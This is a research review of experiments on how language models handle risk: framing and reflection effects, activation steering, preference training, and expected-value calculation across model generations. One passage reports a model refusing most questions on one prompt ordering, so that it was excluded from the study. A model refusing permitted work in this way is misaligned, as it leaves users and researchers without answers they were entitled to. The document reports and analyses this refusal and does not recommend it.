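No experiment has yet established why language models show certainty, reflection and framing effects. The effects may come from descriptions of human behaviour in the training data, from an attitude to risk suggested by a scenario's wording, or from memorisation of famous problems. Training on human feedback may also contribute, but that remains a conjecture. More than one of these explanations could be true.

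Researchers have also tried to change models' attitudes to risk by editing their internal activity or training them further. These methods can make a model take more or less risk on average, but most of the studies did not test whether its choices became more consistent.

### Copying reported behaviour

The clearest evidence of copying comes from *Mimicry without understanding*, in which Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B reports of human choices and then offered them similar choices. In one experiment, the models read a report of an invented study of six coin-toss gambles, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. One version described loss-averse people, most of whom refused to risk $4 or more, and the other described gain-seeking people, most of whom would risk as much as $6. The reported number of participants was either 43 or 10,583.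 The models then accepted or rejected each gamble themselves, with 100 runs per version.

Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated loss aversion from the point at which a model stopped accepting:

λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted)

After the report of loss-averse people, GPT-4o's average lambda was 1.26 with the large sample and 1.22 with the small one. After the report of gain-seeking people, it was 1.07 with both. The two reports produced a larger difference in Qwen, whose average was 1.74 after the first and 0.93 or 0.94 after the second. Sample size made almost no difference for either model, though it should have mattered, because a 60–40 split among 43 people could easily be chance.

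Another experiment had the models read real research on loss aversion. GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09 with nothing to read. It rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which gives an average human lambda of 1.96, and to 1.52 after it read the full article. After the abstract of the reanalysis that put the human value at 1.07, GPT-4o's lambda was 1.04. Qwen's lambda barely changed, at 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts.

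Under this formula, an agent that accepts every gamble with a positive expected value and refuses break-even ones has a lambda of ½ × (6/6 + 6/5) = 1.10, so GPT-4o's starting value of 1.09 is not evidence of loss aversion. An agent that will risk $3 to win $6, but not $4, has a lambda of 1.75. The abstract therefore seems to have led GPT-4o to turn down gambles that were in its favour.

However, the prompt in this experiment included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably mean choosing as the people in the abstract did. The prompt that Yechiam and Tarabeih describe for the invented study has no such instruction, so that study is better evidence of copying. GPT-4o's lambda in that study differed by less than 0.2 between the two reports.

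Both experiments also described the human behaviour in the prompt, so they don't show that reading about it in training has the same effect. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about loss aversion, yet the model showed almost none until a report appeared in the prompt. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that training on descriptions of loss aversion is enough to produce it. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with this literature and one without.

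The models sometimes favoured a currency even when people's reported choices gave no sign of preferring it. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice reveals no liking for Tenits, since 12 is more than 11. Both models still favoured sure payments in Tenits, about as strongly as when people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In that second version, the share of runs that followed people's choice fell from 37.5% when doing so did not lower the expected payoff to 17% when it halved the payoff.

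GPT-4o also copied less when it decided on all six coin-toss gambles together instead of one after another. The reported behaviour then affected only its choice on the gamble with equal gains and losses, where following it does not lower the expected value. This made the model's choices more consistent between reports, at least on the gambles where a wrong choice would have lowered the expected value.

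### The language of the scenario

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne argues that models acquire attitudes to risk along with the language people use to describe decisions. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Every scenario offered half a point for sure, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options had the same expected value. Each model answered the gain and loss versions 25 times apiece.

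Payne scored the sure option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. The table shows the average score under losses minus the average under gains, so a positive number means choices were riskier under losses, as they usually are for people.

| Scenario | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 | +1.84 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.43 |
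| Naval crisis | +0.23 | +0.44 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 | +0.45 | +0.19 |
| Business merger | −0.24 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.36 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Career change | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.51 |

The framing effect averages 0.38 across the three civilian scenarios and 0.22 across the four geopolitical ones. Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, which is true if they are compared with the merger scenario. But the sport scenario has by far the largest effect, and the career scenario has a sizeable effect in the opposite direction.

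The gain and loss versions also describe different situations, which makes the large sporting effect hard to interpret. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so even a small sure lead could win it. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so a sure half-point is useless. A coach who cares only about winning would consistently play safe when tied and gamble when behind. Payne quotes a GPT-4o reply containing roughly this reasoning. Similarly, the loss version of the career scenario mentions widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job.

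The French translation is a better test of language because it keeps the facts the same. Under loss wording, the five models chose one of the two risky options in 75% of their combined answers in each language. Under gain wording, they did so in 32.5% of answers in English and 60% in French. Translation cut the difference between the two wordings from 42 percentage points to 15. This is only one scenario, but the result is hard to explain unless the language itself affects how much risk the models take.

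Payne's other evidence is the purely mathematical version, in which GPT-4o and o3 almost always reported indifference. In that version, Payne set the value of an outcome equal to its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. This effectively told the models to be risk neutral, so indifference was the only correct answer. When Payne required a single choice, both models took the sure option in every valid answer, for gains and losses alike. The models can clearly apply a rule given in the prompt, but the result doesn't show how they would choose if the mathematical prompt didn't define the value of an outcome.

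### Famous problems and human feedback

A model might also gamble on losses because its training text describes people doing so. Payne argues that this can't be the whole explanation, since the scenarios were new and the direction of the effect varied between them. A model that had only memorised "gamble more when losing" would have gambled more on losses in the career scenario too.

Recall may still matter for the disease problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand let GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read information cards, the outbreak described in terms of deaths accounted for most of the framing gap that remained, but they did not test whether recall or the mention of deaths was the cause. Their storm and wildfire scenarios also have 600 units at risk and a sure option that saves a third, yet with cards the two models almost always took that option. Recognising the numbers alone doesn't seem to be enough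 to produce the gap, so the disease story or the deaths must matter as well. Testing an unfamiliar accident with a different death toll could help separate these two explanations.

Recall of the disease story also can't explain most of the framing effect without cards, because all six models still had a gap of at least 23 points in the half of the comparison where only the storm and wildfire scenarios were worded as losses.

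The role of human feedback is more speculative. Developers commonly fine-tune chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer cautious answers. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) hypothesizes that risk preferences emerge from human text and human feedback together. Testing this would require giving a model the same problems before and after feedback training, with nothing else changed.

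The closest evidence is mixed. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that training models to follow instructions amplifies certain biases. Ge and colleagues found no systematic change across the later stages of Olmo 3's training. They attribute the split between reasoning and conversational models largely to mathematical training.

### Irrelevant images

A model's choices can change even when its stated beliefs do not. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 families choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. The stock was either good, gaining 75% of the time, or bad, gaining 25% of the time, and the models had to work out which from past payoffs.

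Before each choice, the model received an image and described the memories the image brought to mind. According to the prompt, the image was unrelated to the investment. After choosing, the model received the stock's payoff and stated the probability that the stock was good.

A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5. For a model that puts the chance of a good stock at p, the average payoff in dollars is therefore

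5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

The stock beats the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. The models' stated probabilities were close to the correct ones and hardly varied with the image, but their choices varied with it. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the share choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8 points, but ten groups have only nine steps between them, so about 15 points is a fairer estimate. The raw share rose from just under 40% to about 52%.

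The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models. It seems to come from the description the model wrote of the image, since that description stayed in the conversation. Even for the same image, a more cheerful description made the model more likely to choose the stock.

The order of the questions explains part of the contrast between beliefs and choices. The choice came straight after the image, and the probability question came later, after the payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image, the image had a small but statistically significant effect on the stated probability too.

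The images also explain only part of the mismatch, since a large mismatch remained when Zheng removed them. Overall, the models chose the stock 46% of the time, far more often than their stated probabilities justified. They didn't need to choose the stock to learn its payoff, because they saw it whichever asset they chose, so information-seeking can't explain the mismatch. Telling them to base the choice only on their stated probability didn't eliminate it either.

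In prospect theory tests, a change in a model's risk-taking may not come from a change in how it judges probabilities. A researcher who looks only at the model's choices can't tell whether it did.

### Steering internal activity

Zhu and colleagues changed Gemma-2-9B's attitude to risk without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers asked Gemma how appealing various gambles were and recorded the activations. They then used a regression to find the pattern of activations, v, that best predicted the preferences they had mapped earlier. While the model was making new choices, they added a multiple of this pattern to its activations h:

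h′ = h + c × v

A positive c should make the model bolder and a negative one more cautious. Zhu and colleagues tested this on two choices, an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000 and a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, each posed both as gains and as losses. The choices moved as intended, and the same pattern also changed how risky the model rated everyday activities. A pattern derived from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on choices.

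This is good evidence that researchers can control the model's average attitude to risk, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the model became more consistent. Their score averages the change over all four gambles, whereas removing a reflection effect requires changes in opposite directions, with the model choosing the gamble more often for gains and less often for losses.

Strong steering can make a model look more consistent than it is, as the information cards may have done. Suppose a model gambles on 20% of gains and 80% of losses, and steering multiplies its odds of gambling by 50 in both cases. It will then gamble on about 93% of gains and 99.5% of losses, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to about 7 only because the model now gambles almost every time.

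*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) compares steering a model internally with asking it to be more risk averse. The steering used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features. In one test, models chose between a technology start-up and a municipal bond fund. As the requests for caution grew stronger, the choices changed in abrupt jumps, both in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in the much larger GPT-5.5. A user who asks for slightly more caution may therefore get no change or a complete reversal. Like Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this test measures how far choices move, not whether they agree across gains and losses.

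*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also reports that risk attitudes can be steered, but calls its first results more qualitative than quantitative.

### Training toward a chosen attitude to risk

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Olmo 2 7B, to match the risk preferences of 400 fictional people. Each model read a description of each person and labelled them risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers then paired a statement that fitted the label with one that did not, and used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the first and less likely to produce the second. Because the labels came from the models, the training could also reinforce stereotypes. Llama labelled 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women.

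To test the result, Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the models' choices on behalf of new fictional people. Most of the parameters moved in the intended direction, but mainly for losses. For people who avoid risk in both gains and losses, Llama's lambda, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, rose from 0.32 to 0.55. The trained model therefore still counted losses about half as heavily as gains, when loss aversion would require a lambda above 1. The exponent for gains changed by less than 0.01 in every group.

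This training changed the averages, but Liu and colleagues did not design it to make choices consistent. One of their four target groups is cautious with gains and takes risks with losses, which is the reflection effect. The test also couldn't detect erratic choices within a list of sure amounts, because the prompt required each list of answers to switch from "accept" to "reject" exactly once.

Training on unrelated text can also shift risk-taking. Zheng fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news, then gave them the investment task with short texts in place of images. The copy trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news chose it 34% of the time. Copies trained on invented positive and negative restaurant reviews chose it 51% and 42% of the time, respectively. The good-news copy's choices matched its own stated probabilities less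 closely than the bad-news copy's did.

### Reducing bias directly

Huang and colleagues tested consistency directly by giving GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each task with and without a trigger for a bias, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate. For the judgement tasks, they counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer without the trigger.

Prompts that warned against bias made models much less likely to favour an option because of its position in a list, which raised their score on this measure by 40.5 points. But the prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the judgement tasks, which include anchoring and sunk costs. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that telling a model to act as a rational investor barely helped, while describing the biases to avoid made its answers worse.

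Huang and colleagues then steered Llama and Qwen. They measured how activations differed between prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference while the model answered. The share of biased answers fell by 26–32%. However, random changes to the activations also reduced bias, and the learned changes did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. Steering Qwen against judgement biases also lowered its average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points, although Llama's fell by less than one point.

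These results may not carry over to gains and losses, because the tasks cover other biases. For gain and loss wording, canonicalisation has improved consistency the most so far. It rewrites the user's question and leaves the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues list as future work training a model to be aware of its biases.

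## Newer models and expected-value calculation

In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues reported that newer language models are closer to risk neutral than older ones and less easily swayed by irrelevant changes to a prompt. Two years earlier, by contrast, newer and larger models had appeared to give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they choose by calculating expected value. The evidence for this is good for small, abstract gambles but weaker for large sums, choices made on a person's behalf and realistic scenarios. None of the gambles involved losses.

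### The ladder of sure amounts

The stability tests use one gamble, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The model chooses between this gamble and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, in steps of one. Mikaelson and colleagues posed each of the eleven choices 50 times and fitted a curve to how often the model took the sure amount. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which this curve crosses 50%.

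The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model can easily have a certainty equivalent of 9.5. Such a model takes the gamble over a sure 9, takes a sure 11 over the gamble, and is indifferent at 10. If it always takes the sure 10, the curve crosses at 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. If it always takes the gamble instead, the curve crosses at 10.5. Any certainty equivalent between 9.5 and 10.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality.

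Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if its certainty equivalent stays the same when they change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. They call it consistent if its attitude to risk also stays the same when they change something that might matter, such as the size of the payoffs or who receives them. Unlike instability, inconsistency in this sense may not be a fault, since it can be sensible to take more care with a pension than with ten dollars.

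### Fifteen OpenAI models

The clearest trend comes from fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. An agent with prospect theory's median parameters from 1992 would value the gamble at about 7.5, close to GPT-4.1's figure. But an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = x^0.71 would give the same answer, so this figure alone can't show that GPT-4.1 followed prospect theory.

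The smaller models' results changed less regularly across generations. The smallest model had a certainty equivalent of 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation and 7.06 in the GPT-5.4 generation. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 mini as risk seeking because its certainty equivalent was 10.02, but that is within the neutral range.) With a few exceptions, newer and larger models were also more stable. The researchers ran all fifteen models without built-in reasoning, so the trend does not just reflect the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

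They then tested four recent models from different companies, using each provider's default reasoning setting. The table shows how many tokens the certainty equivalent moved. The first column gives the standard deviation for an unchanged prompt, and the others give the differences between versions of the prompt.

| Model | Same prompt | Rephrased | Detail added | Option order | Amounts together or separate | Answer format |
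|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Higher figures mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. The columns for rephrasing and added detail cover only the 80% of versions whose results varied least, so a zero there doesn't rule out that some wording affected the model's results.

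Mikaelson and colleagues left out Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many questions. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls. The trend towards stability therefore leaves out a recent model with a very large order effect.

### Why calculation would make a model steadier

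A correct expected-value calculation gives the same result however the question is framed. If newer models calculate more often and act on the result, their choices should become more stable and more risk neutral at the same time.

Two results from earlier GPT models support this account. The models were closer to risk neutral when they saw all eleven sure amounts in one prompt, and when they explained their thinking before answering. The effect of explaining is the stronger evidence, because a model that must answer at once can't write out the calculation. The effect of seeing the full list is weaker evidence because the sure amounts are centred on 10, so a model could switch in the middle without calculating anything. That can't explain the newest models' choices, since all of those in the table except Opus 5 switched at the same point whether or not they saw the full list.

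Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using token gambles and realistic scenarios. They had two other models read the explanations for all 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models, including most of the older ones, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these explanations. The exceptions were GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

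Older models more often chose based on the scenario's story even when expected value favored another option. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of replies that ignored the scenario rose in all seven families, from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Newer models therefore seem to differ mainly in acting on a calculation that older models could already do. This interpretation assumes that the models' explanations of their choices are accurate, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be.

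Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 are exceptions to the trend. Both responded more to the size and spread of plain numerical gambles than their predecessors did, and GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the eight models whose choices on such gambles were usable.

### Stable answers that do not maximise expected value

In some scenarios, a low outcome has a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models answered these cautiously, and changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the ladder's range. It moved by 15% to 24% in scenarios where a low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. Before the prompt change, answers in both kinds of scenario were equally far from expected value.

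Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a model is stable when the scenario leaves it one clear rule, whether that rule is "maximise the expected value" or "never cross the threshold". This comparison uses only three scenarios of each kind, but it shows that stability alone is not evidence of expected-value calculation. Never crossing the threshold can also be consistent with expected utility theory, if closing the bridge is bad enough.

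### Larger stakes

In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value, or $9.2 million for sure instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Over the same range, this discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

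The prompt gave the expected value of each gamble, so the models' caution can't come from a failure to calculate it. GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly stable on the 20-token gamble, but it does not maximise expected value in general.

Caution that grows with the stakes is still compatible with expected utility. An agent with logarithmic utility and $100,000 of other wealth would be almost neutral about the $10 gamble and would accept about 13% less than expected value at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the models behave this way, but suggest that they may be reproducing human caution about large stakes or showing caution learned in later training.

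### Choosing for a person

Nine models also chose between the 20-token gamble and sure amounts on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI. When choosing for a person or another AI, they had to estimate the recipient's preferences. The table gives certainty equivalents for the five models that distinguished between recipients.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
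| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would then give up about a fifth of the gamble's expected value. Llama's figures are all within the neutral range, so it may only have resolved the tie at 10 differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no reliable distinction.

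Since most people are risk averse, a person may well want the extra caution. A model that ignores the recipient is easier to predict, but it could serve a cautious user badly.

Caution also increased when the researchers told models that the tokens would determine something else, such as money for the person or computing power for the AI. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol again did not change.

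### Realistic scenarios

Most models stayed close to risk neutral across thirteen realistic scenarios, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. In one of these, an AI chooses between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, writing that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If so, the choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because it is not trying to maximise the number of independent decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the average of 45 and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

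*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that expected-value calculation fully explains the models' choices. It ranked six models by how cautious they were in each of three tasks. Without Grok 4, the ranking was the same in every task. If models only maximised expected value, they would not differ consistently in caution. However, dropping the one model that didn't fit makes the agreement look stronger than it was.

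### What the trend leaves out

None of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles has a negative payoff. The worst outcome of the token gamble is zero, and the large-stakes gambles always pay something. Some realistic scenarios describe a drop, such as a falling satisfaction score, but the researchers never pair these drops with matching gains. The trend towards risk neutrality therefore does not directly show whether newer models treat gains and losses consistently.

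The closest evidence on losses comes from Marks and Vollberg, whose results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano are compatible with a reflection effect only when the options have equal or nearly equal expected values. Several of the models Mikaelson and colleagues tested take the sure option when gains have equal expected values. Running the same ladder with negative payoffs would show whether these models also choose the sure loss or gamble, as people tend to.

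### A game with an infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game tests what models do when expected value gives no usable answer. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. In June 2026, *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* asked 28 models, most with their reasoning mode switched off, for the most they would pay. At temperature 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite amount, and the median was $10, which resembles human answers.

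The study then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if heads never came up. The expected value of this version is $21, with $1 from each toss and $1 from the final prize. The study classed 26 of the 28 models as following the calculation, which nearly always meant that they bid exactly $21.

These bids are inconsistent with each other. The limited game never pays more than the original, and it pays less whenever the first 20 tosses are all tails. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid no more for it than for the original. Yet the figures imply that at least 12 models bid more than twice as much for the limited game. A utility function that rises with money can explain caution about large stakes, but it can't explain these bids. A likely explanation is that the models calculate the expected value when the sum is finite and otherwise give a number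 that sounds reasonable.

In other versions, which gave models $100 or $10,000 to spend, 13 models were willing to pay their entire $10,000 or set no limit. A player who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of making a profit. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made some answers more human-like, but at temperature 0, 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same non-human category.

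The study excluded models that couldn't work out the game's expected value, so its sample favours models that calculate. It also had no people answer the same prompts. The "human-like" label comes from earlier research, but the incoherence between the two bids does not depend on it.

### Preference or miscalculation in people

Economists disagree about whether prospect theory describes people's preferences or their mistakes in calculation. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports the box experiment that Horton and colleagues later adapted for language models. Its riskless condition, which Oprea calls a mirror, pays the average value of 100 boxes instead of the contents of one random box.

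The 184 people in the main experiment showed the fourfold pattern about as strongly for mirrors as for lotteries. They also showed loss aversion where no loss was possible. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries rather than from attitudes to risk.

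In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply that the experiment confused its participants. Three-quarters made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

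Confusion can also produce results that look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. Asking for a choice between two options avoids this problem, because random answers then move the result towards 50-50. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by George Wu. When the options were lotteries, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but they did not do so when the options were mirrors.

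In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the pattern survives among people who made no comprehension errors if one uses the mean instead of the median. About 75% of departures from expected value went in the direction that prospect theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, if the scale ran from $0 to $25, purely random answers would go in that direction more than 80% of the time for chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. Oprea's better evidence is that errors on mirrors still predict behaviour with lotteries in this group. Most plausibly, mistakes account for some of the human pattern, but many people who understand the task still have the preferences that prospect theory describes.

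Miscalculation explains few of the older models' departures from expected value in the gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues used, since most of these models stated the correct expected value and then chose against it. But those gambles all had even odds, while the dispute about people mainly concerns small and large probabilities. For those probabilities, Horton and colleagues' results suggest that miscalculation may explain more, since models that showed the fourfold pattern for lotteries also showed it for mirrors.

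## What gain-loss inconsistency means for trusting a model

The main argument against relying on an inconsistent model is that its answers can cost money even when each one looks sensible. The clearest example is the pair of simultaneous decisions in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article.

### How two sensible answers lose money together

Suppose a company asks a model about two lawsuits. In one, the company is suing a supplier and can either settle for $240,000 or go to court for a 25% chance of winning $1 million. In the other, a customer is suing the company, which can either pay $750,000 to settle or go to court and face a 75% chance of losing $1 million. These choices match Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions, with every amount multiplied by 1,000. A model that answers as most of their participants did will recommend settling with the supplier and going to court against the customer.

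| Advice (results in thousands of dollars) | 25% chance | 75% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle with the supplier, fight the customer | 240 + 0 = 240 | 240 − 1,000 = −760 | −510 |
| Fight the supplier, settle with the customer | 1,000 − 750 = 250 | 0 − 750 = −750 | −500 |

Following the opposite advice leaves a person $10,000 better off in both columns at the same odds, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

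Because the lawsuits are separate, the company could get lucky and do better with the worse advice, for example by beating the customer in court when it would have lost to the supplier. But whatever sum the company hopes to reach, it is at least as likely to reach it with the better advice as with the worse. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

The loss becomes certain if a single draw decides both gambles. If a ticket has a 25% chance of paying $1,000, taking a sure $240 instead amounts to selling the ticket for $240. A 75% chance of losing $1,000 is the same as a sure loss of $1,000 plus the ticket, so choosing it over a sure loss of $750 amounts to buying the ticket for $250. Someone who makes both choices sells the ticket for $240 and buys it back for $250, losing $10.

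Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the original classroom experiment and found that 28% of participants chose the dominated pair when small sums of real money were at stake. About 60% did so with large hypothetical sums. When participants could choose directly among the four combinations, 0% chose the dominated one in the laboratory and 6% did in a survey of the American public.

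### What the argument proves

Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that the problem extends well beyond prospect theory. It comes from narrow bracketing, or judging each decision separately. Their proof uses the risk premium, a gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. If adding the same sum to every payoff of a gamble changes the agent's risk premium, there is a pair of offers on which the agent will give up almost the full amount of that change.

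Even an agent that obeys expected utility can make this mistake. Suppose it has $2,000 and logarithmic utility. It values an even chance of gaining $1,000 at √(2,000 × 3,000) − 2,000 = $449, so it prefers that gamble to a sure $440. An even chance of losing $1,000 is as bad for it as a sure loss of 2,000 − √(1,000 × 2,000) = $586, so it prefers to lose $580 for certain. Together, these choices give it an even chance of finishing $420 up or $580 down. The opposite choices would leave it $440 up or $560 down with the same odds, which is $20 better either way.

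The dominated pair therefore counts more against judging decisions separately than against the reflection effect. A model could pass every test of gain and loss wording and still choose a dominated pair. Among agents that obey expected utility, only those whose risk premium never changes with their wealth are sure to avoid this. They include agents that maximise expected value, so the newer models that do this on small gambles should avoid dominated pairs there.

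Language models may be especially exposed to the problem because they can't combine two questions asked in separate conversations. Putting both questions in one prompt may not be enough. Bini and colleagues did this in their tests, and three of the four largest models still switched between gains and losses as if they had ignored the initial gift. Researchers do not seem to have given Tversky and Kahneman's pair to language models, so nobody knows how often models would choose the dominated combination.

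It is also unclear how much harm such inconsistency does in practice. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for evidence that it harms people. They found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, such as choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on another. Only four of these articles tested whether the reversals were costly. In those four, trading against the participants made the reversals less frequent or less costly. In one, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. For framing, the only evidence of harm was indirect, from a few negotiation studies. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that there is none.

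The finding that people learn is little reason to trust models, because a model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't learn from a bad trade in an earlier one unless its developer retrains it or gives it a memory. Someone who finds a profitable pair of questions could also use it on every copy of the model.

### Whoever words the question can steer the answer

In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests without information cards, changing the wording shifted the share of sure choices by as much as 79 percentage points. A seller or litigant who writes the summary a model reads could therefore influence its answer without saying anything false.

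People can be steered in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an insurance policy covering fire but not flood can be seen as full protection against fire or as partial protection against losing property. They also cite a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working in half of cases.

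A model's stated confidence doesn't reveal gain-loss inconsistency. In Zhang and colleagues' study of advice, models rated their confidence 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale when the same odds were worded as losses rather than gains.

Some psychologists defend framing effects by arguing that a speaker's choice of words carries information. That defence works best when the speaker is honest and well informed. If the speaker wants a particular answer, a model whose answers follow the wording is easier to manipulate.

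### Checks that miss the problem

An evaluator who tests a model only on gains can miss its inconsistency. Without cards, for example, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option every time under gain wording but only 38% of the time under loss wording.

Gain-loss inconsistency matters because medical, legal and insurance questions often involve only bad outcomes. A patient may have to choose between a certain side effect and a small risk of a serious one, and a defendant between paying a settlement and risking a larger judgment. Buying insurance means accepting a small sure loss to avoid an unlikely large one, and researchers have hardly tested models on choices with such low probabilities.

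Good results on gains don't show how a model will answer about losses. This is a stronger reason for concern than the evidence that models answer more randomly about losses, which is weak.

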